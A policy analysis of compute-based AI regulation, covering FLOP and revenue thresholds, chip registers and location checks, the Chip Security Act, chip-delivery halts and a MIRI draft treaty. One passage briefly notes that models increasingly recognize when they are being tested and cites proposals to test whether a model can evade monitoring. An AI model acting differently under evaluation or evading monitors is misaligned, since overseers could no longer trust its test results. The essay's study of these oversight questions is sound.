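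Distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, gives the new model some of the results of a large training run without repeating it. As Orrick describes it, SB 53 counts the computation spent on the new model and doesn't mention the computation spent on the model it learned from. New York's original act had a separate test for distilled models, which applied if computing costs exceeded $5 million. The final definition of a frontier model in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* omits that test.

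Developers can also replace training with heavier inference. *Beyond Training* suggests that an ability needing 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or makes many attempts. These figures are illustrative, not measured. The developer would save almost all of the $190 million but pay more for every answer. That could suit an attacker who needs a few good answers, but it would be expensive for a company with millions of users.

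### What a FLOP line does well

A developer can estimate a model's training computation before the run starts, because it chooses the chips and the schedule, but it can't test the model's abilities until the model exists. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* directs the state of California to consider the advantage of this early estimate when it reviews the definitions. The section lists three aims: developers should be able to tell early whether the law covers them, the legal test should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify the result.

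Training computation does well on the first two, and for now it also keeps the number of regulated companies small. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year, so a computation threshold places little burden on the rest of the industry. This becomes less true as the cost of crossing a fixed threshold falls.

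A compute threshold gives early notice only if developers must report the training runs they plan. If all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 site worked on one run at 40% utilization, it would pass the EU threshold in under five hours and the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP in about two days. Even the 208,000 H100s that $10 billion can rent for two years would reach 10^26 FLOP in only two weeks. A report filed after a model crosses the threshold could therefore arrive when training is almost over.

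Outside verification is the weakest point of these thresholds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that no existing regime has an independent technical way to check that a reported total is accurate or that a developer has disclosed every run. An inspector with access could compare the hardware-based total with the architecture-based one, and both with the developer's cloud bills. A tenfold difference would be difficult to hide from such an inspector, but a difference of 20 or 30% could easily come from honest disagreement about utilization. A difference of that size would matter for any model close to the threshold.

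*Beyond Training* proposes using a compute threshold only as a first screen. It is acceptable for such a threshold to include some harmless models if the duties it triggers are light. Missing dangerous models is a more serious failure, and judging by the Claude figures, the 10^26 threshold already appears to miss some.

### Moving the line or using another test

A higher threshold would cover fewer small developers. To keep the cost of reaching it at $190 million, lawmakers would have to raise it from 10^26 FLOP about sevenfold by 2031. If the largest training run grew fourfold a year, they would have to raise the threshold about a thousandfold to keep up, though the supply of chips would probably slow that growth first. But as algorithms improve, a higher threshold also excludes more models with dangerous abilities. Lawmakers therefore have reason to raise the threshold over time if they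 want to regulate the biggest developers, but to lower it if they are worried about a particular ability.

Anthropic has recommended since June 2026 that the threshold for large developers be lowered to 10^25 FLOP, and McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals. David Sacks, a technology investor and former White House AI adviser, objected in October that a bill Anthropic drafted with this threshold would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The falling cost of computation supports his objection if the threshold applies to everyone, but the objection is much weaker if the heavier duties apply only to companies with large revenues.

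Revenue is easy to verify from company accounts, and a revenue threshold spares small companies the heavier duties. But revenue does not measure anything about the model. A new developer with $10 billion from investors and no product could train a model with far more than 10^26 FLOP and still avoid the heavier duties in all three states.

A threshold based on training cost would adjust automatically as chips improve. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, set its cost threshold at $100 million. At October 2026 rents, that pays for about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and if the 49% trend continues, it would pay for nearly 4 × 10^26 in 2031. But lawmakers have to specify how to calculate the cost, because a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost more than $100 million at rental prices but less than that on the amortized cost of chips the developer owns.

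Capability tests are the most direct measure of what regulators care about, but they come late, and models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. Kaplan proposes combining several measures, including capability benchmarks after training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, tracking how much AI speeds up research, and placing outside auditors inside the companies. He also wants developers to wait before using a new model internally to build its successor. These measures would catch an efficient model that a FLOP threshold misses, but regulators would need much more staff and access to use them.

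California may move in this direction. In November 2026, a group of experts convened by Governor Newsom recommended baseline safety standards for all AI companies, independent testing during training and before release, and state power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The group also recommended that developers be required to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). This disclosure would cover experiments and internal use, which a threshold for a single model leaves out. The recommendations need new legislation to take effect.

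Changing a threshold can take years. The European Commission can update its threshold through a delegated act, which doesn't need a full vote of Parliament, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025). California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes for the legislature to make. Its first report is due by January 1, 2027, with another due every year after that, according to State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

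Laws would make better use of both measures if they set a low computation threshold for notifying regulators and used capability tests to decide which models need stricter oversight. A developer could report a planned run at little cost, and the revenue test could still spare small companies the expense of audits and published frameworks. But a small company whose model showed a dangerous ability would need stricter oversight, whatever its revenue.

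## Using the supply of chips to monitor or slow frontier training

To verify a reported training run or slow training down, a regulator needs to know who has enough chips to train frontier models. Chip suppliers can help, because a few companies make nearly all accelerators and new clusters take months or years to build. The tools range from sales reports to international limits on how many chips anyone may connect.

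### Reports of orders and new clusters

Reporting requirements are the least burdensome tool, since chip designers and server makers already record what they sell and to whom. The 2023 executive order that required reports of very large clusters is no longer in force, and the federal reporting duties added in November 2026 concern exports.

Export license records are only a rough guide to who has the chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. A regulator therefore needs reports of deliveries as well as approvals.

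How much warning a regulator gets depends on which step it can see. The table uses the waiting times estimated earlier.

| What a regulator could see | Notice before training can start | Who has the information |
|---|---|---|
| Request for a new grid connection | 4–7 years in crowded regions | utility |
| Start of construction on a gigawatt site | about 2 years | permit office, anyone with satellite images |
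| Order for racks without a reservation | 8½–14 months | chip designer, server maker |
| Delivery of racks to a finished building | 1–2 months | server maker, data-center operator |
| Contract to rent chips already running | a few weeks at most | cloud company |
| Switch of a developer's own chips to training | little or none | developer |

Outsiders can already forecast the computing capacity of some data centers. In November 2026 Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion data center to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. Using all of them for one training run, for 100 days at 40% utilization, would provide 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP, about 25 times Grok 4's total. A government could therefore estimate more than a year ahead how large a run Meta might attempt there, but it would not know whether Meta was planning one.

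Data centers' plans for electricity may soon provide another early sign. Under a law that President Trump signed on December 3, federal regulators will require new data centers to have plans to pay for the extra demand or build their own power supply, according to AP's *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects*. The requirement is meant to protect household bills, but a plan stated in megawatts would also show the size of a site, though probably not which developer will use it.

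Regulators get much less warning when a developer uses rented or reassigned chips. When Anthropic took over xAI's Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents changed users without any construction or delivery. At 40% utilization, a cluster of that size can perform 10^26 FLOP in about ten days. A regulator can learn from chip orders and data center construction that larger runs are becoming possible, but only the developer or its cloud company can warn it about a particular run.

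### Customer checks and registers of chips

Cloud companies know who is renting their chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security already requires foreign data centers and their suppliers to look for Chinese ownership among customers. Software can search corporate filings for hidden owners, but *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) considers this useful only for screening buyers before a sale, not for monitoring them afterward. A customer's identity also reveals little about its training plans. To learn about those plans, regulators would need cloud companies to report every very large rental, even by well-known American developers, who would regard the information as a trade secret.

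A register would go further by listing where each chip is and who uses it. The proposed Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department keep such a register for exported chips and demand the necessary information from anyone who designs, sells or guards them. Michigan congressman Huizenga offered this version of the bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (June 2026).

The register would not cover chips in the United States, where Epoch AI's customs-based estimate places 72% of the computing power delivered since 2022. It could help investigators trace smuggled chips, but it would leave out Colossus 2 and most of the other sites where American developers train frontier models.

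A register is also easier to apply to new chips than to old ones. If total capacity sold keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, the chips sold before a register begins will make up 40% of the total after one year and 16% after two. But Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that believes advanced AI could cause human extinction.

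An owner that hid 1% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 could use the hidden chips to repeat Grok 4's training in about 73 days.

### Checking where a chip is

Location checks would help keep a register accurate after the chips are sold. Recent accelerators can prove their identity with a cryptographic signature. In the method described in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message and measures how long the signed reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on the distance:

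maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip replies to a server within 10 milliseconds, it is no more than 1,500 kilometers from that server. If the server is in Johor, Malaysia, the chip can't be in mainland China, which is about 2,000 kilometers away at its nearest. Signals in real networks travel more slowly than light in a vacuum, so a slow reply doesn't prove that a chip has moved.

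A smuggler can delay a chip's reply to the server but can't speed it up. To fake a chip's location, the smuggler would have to copy its secret key or get another machine near the server to answer for it. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the checks, concedes that software checks are easier to defeat than protections built into the chip, but argues that they would still deter large smugglers, who would need to fake the locations of thousands of chips.

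The method works on the H100 in demonstrations. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. That seems plausible for the servers and software, but investigating suspicious results would cost more. Avellar recommends starting with delay checks and sending inspectors only when something looks wrong. Remote video tours are cheaper than visits, but AI can now generate convincing fakes. Delay checks also can't track chips in crates or warehouses, where smugglers may divert them before anyone switches them on.

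Some companies already track their chips. Two sources told Reuters that Google's parent, Alphabet, uses a tracking system for its own accelerators, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. On November 30, Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its Fleet Intelligence software to confirm which chips they have and where. The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, and AWS alone plans to install that many every five weeks.

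Even perfect data on chip locations would show only the largest training run each owner could carry out. A government would still need inspectors, developers' reports or new technology to find out whether a run was under way.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require location checks or a substitute for exported advanced AI chips. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and a House committee approved it in March 2026. By November the Senate had added it to its version of the annual defense bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Support grew after new smuggling allegations against Megaspeed and reports about its ties to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who resigned in November and returned 11 days later.

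On December 3 Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach the act to the final defense bill, according to The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs*. Congress had not yet passed the bill or released its text, but people involved said negotiators had changed the act very little. The bill will probably become law, because Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century.

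Under the June text, the Commerce Department would have a year after enactment to issue a final rule, so if the bill becomes law around the end of 2026, the rule should follow around the end of 2027. The department could accept delay checks, regular audits of the site, or statements from a US company that controls the chips. The requirement would apply to chips when they are exported or change hands abroad, so it apparently would not cover chips that stay where they are.

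The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the government would need ten more employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. It expects new duties on private companies to cost less than $214 million a year. The second estimate covers only requests for information from companies that don't need an export license. It leaves out what licensed exporters would spend on the security measures, because the budget office doesn't count license conditions as new mandates. Ten employees seems few for an agency that, in Avellar's view, would still be short of resources with the $450 million budget requested for 2027.

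Chipmakers and security specialists have objected on several grounds. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, one of the act's sponsors, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could track the chips. Nvidia put nothing in writing and hasn't confirmed his account, but its decision to require tracking software makes the industry's objection much harder to defend.

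The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law warns that the new mechanisms could give attackers a way into the chips. It compares them to the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device with a built-in way for the US government to read messages. Only one commercial phone used the Clipper chip. Nvidia has made a similar argument, with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware."

The June text of the Chip Security Act says that nothing in the act directs the Commerce Department to require a kill switch, but it leaves the department's other powers intact. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the act, overstates this in *The Chip Security Act* when it says that the act explicitly forbids such features. Still, having a chip send a signed reply to a timing message is much less dangerous than building in a way to read its data or shut it down. The risk comes mainly from flaws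 in the software, and audits would prevent it.

This criticism applies more strongly to Foster's next proposal. He plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require every advanced chip to have a license to operate and to confirm that license before connecting. An authority that could withhold those licenses could in effect switch off other people's computers, and so could anyone who broke into its systems.

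A central record of chip owners and locations would also be valuable to competitors and foreign spies. The June text requires the department to prioritize confidentiality and cybersecurity, but only when it designs later improvements to the scheme. The first version should have the same protection.

Tracking could also push foreign customers toward chips from other countries. The text allows the department to waive the requirements if they unduly burden American competitiveness and untracked foreign chips are available in sufficient volume. The volume condition is far from met because Huawei makes so few chips, though that could change in the 2030s.

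### What a halt in deliveries would do

A government could also try to slow training by stopping the supply of new chips. Suppose the total computing power ever sold grows 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which Epoch AI finds quarterly sales growing. The chips sold in the last year then make up this share of the total:

last year's share = 1 − 1/2.5 = 60%

If deliveries stopped, developers would keep that 60% and everything they had bought before. If their total capacity on that day were 100, it would stay at 100 instead of growing to 250 after one year and 625 after two. After two years, they would have 16% of the capacity they would otherwise have had.

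If governments stopped chip deliveries, working capacity would keep growing for a few months as chips already delivered were installed. On Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025, installing those chips would have increased working capacity by 25 to 67%, depending on how long installation takes. If governments instead stopped only the production of new wafers, about 16 weeks' worth of unfinished chips would also be completed and reach customers, increasing the total sold by about a third.

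Training runs could grow for longer than that. On the trends used earlier, the largest run needs about 4.5% of the world's working chips for 100 days in December 2026. A developer with an eighth of the world's chips could make that run almost three times larger by using all of them, and at fivefold growth a year it would reach that limit in about eight months. Better algorithms would still improve models after that. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year.

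A halt in chip supply would have little effect on the largest training runs in the first few months, but a large effect after a year or two. Developers would have to serve fewer users and run fewer experiments sooner than that, because they would need to take chips from both to keep enlarging their largest runs.

A general halt to AI chip sales would be extremely expensive. Nvidia alone could lose up to about $740 billion of sales in its next fiscal year, and it would still owe its suppliers for parts. US export rules could stop many sales abroad, but they don't cover domestic sales, so a general halt would need other legal powers. China would also have to join, or Huawei would continue to expand.

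### Proposals to set the pace through chips

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The signatories want governments to be able to slow development later if they choose to. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the statement doesn't call for a pause.

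The case for a shared mechanism is that any developer that slows down alone falls behind, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains. The central request doesn't mention chips, but counting them is one of the few ways rivals can check on each other without relying on trust. Avellar suggests that methods developed to enforce export controls could later help verify international agreements.

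Draft agreements of this kind predate the letter. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, borrowing from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The more detailed MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a twentieth of the computation used to train GPT-4, and require approval for runs above 10^22 FLOP. It would also limit how much computation developers could use to further train existing models.

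The draft would enforce these limits by requiring any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. At 40% utilization, 16 H100s would take 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and five years to reach 10^24, so an owner with a small hidden cluster couldn't finish a banned run in a useful time. The cluster limit is much stricter than the US threshold for Chinese customers abroad, which equals 758 H100s.

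Countries would have 120 days to gather these clusters into declared facilities and register them. They would then have to update the register every 90 days, and to give at least 14 days' notice and get approval before moving chips. Large data centers could probably meet the deadline by declaring their existing buildings. Owners of smaller clusters would have more trouble if they had to move their chips, because powered buildings were already scarce in 2026.

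Algorithmic progress would soon weaken the cluster limit. If the computation needed for a given ability fell threefold a year, the limit of 16 H100s would have to shrink to about five after one year and to less than one after three to remain as strict. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to restrict research that makes training more efficient, though they admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Such restrictions would also be much harder to verify than a count of chips.

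The draft would give governments a great deal of power. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to give written approval for even a training run of 10^22 FLOP, which costs about $19,000 at October 2026 rents, a price many university groups could afford. The United States and China could each veto decisions by the agreement's technical body.

Scher and colleagues at MIRI reply that without an agreement, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence, which would concentrate power far more than the agreement would. They suggest narrow legal powers, shared control and public reporting to prevent abuse. Their reply would persuade only readers who think superintelligence is likely to arrive soon. Someone who doubts this would see the inspections and research bans as definite burdens with only a speculative benefit. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments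 don't yet have the political will for the full agreement, and propose building up to it in stages.

### Chips stockpiled during a pause

A pause could be followed by a sudden jump in training. If it stopped deliveries for a year but factories kept producing on trend, warehouses would hold 150 units of computing power for every 100 in service. Once the pause ended, capacity could grow to 2.5 times its previous level, as quickly as owners could find buildings and electricity. This is a practical concern because Nvidia's contracts give suppliers a reason to keep making parts during a pause.

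Chips already installed create a similar risk during the pause. A country that left the agreement could start a large training run immediately, leaving others little time to respond. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this and estimate that if governments dismantled existing chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding could take a decade or more. They chose to keep the chips so that people could continue using existing AI models, and rely on inspections and the threat of enforcement to deter countries from leaving.

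Governments could avoid most of the stockpile by limiting production instead of deliveries. Memory makers and TSMC could then move some capacity back to phones and PCs, which were short of parts in 2026. If some chips had already accumulated, governments could let owners connect only a fixed number each month. A production limit would need the cooperation of Taiwan and South Korea, whose largest companies would lose some of their most profitable sales.
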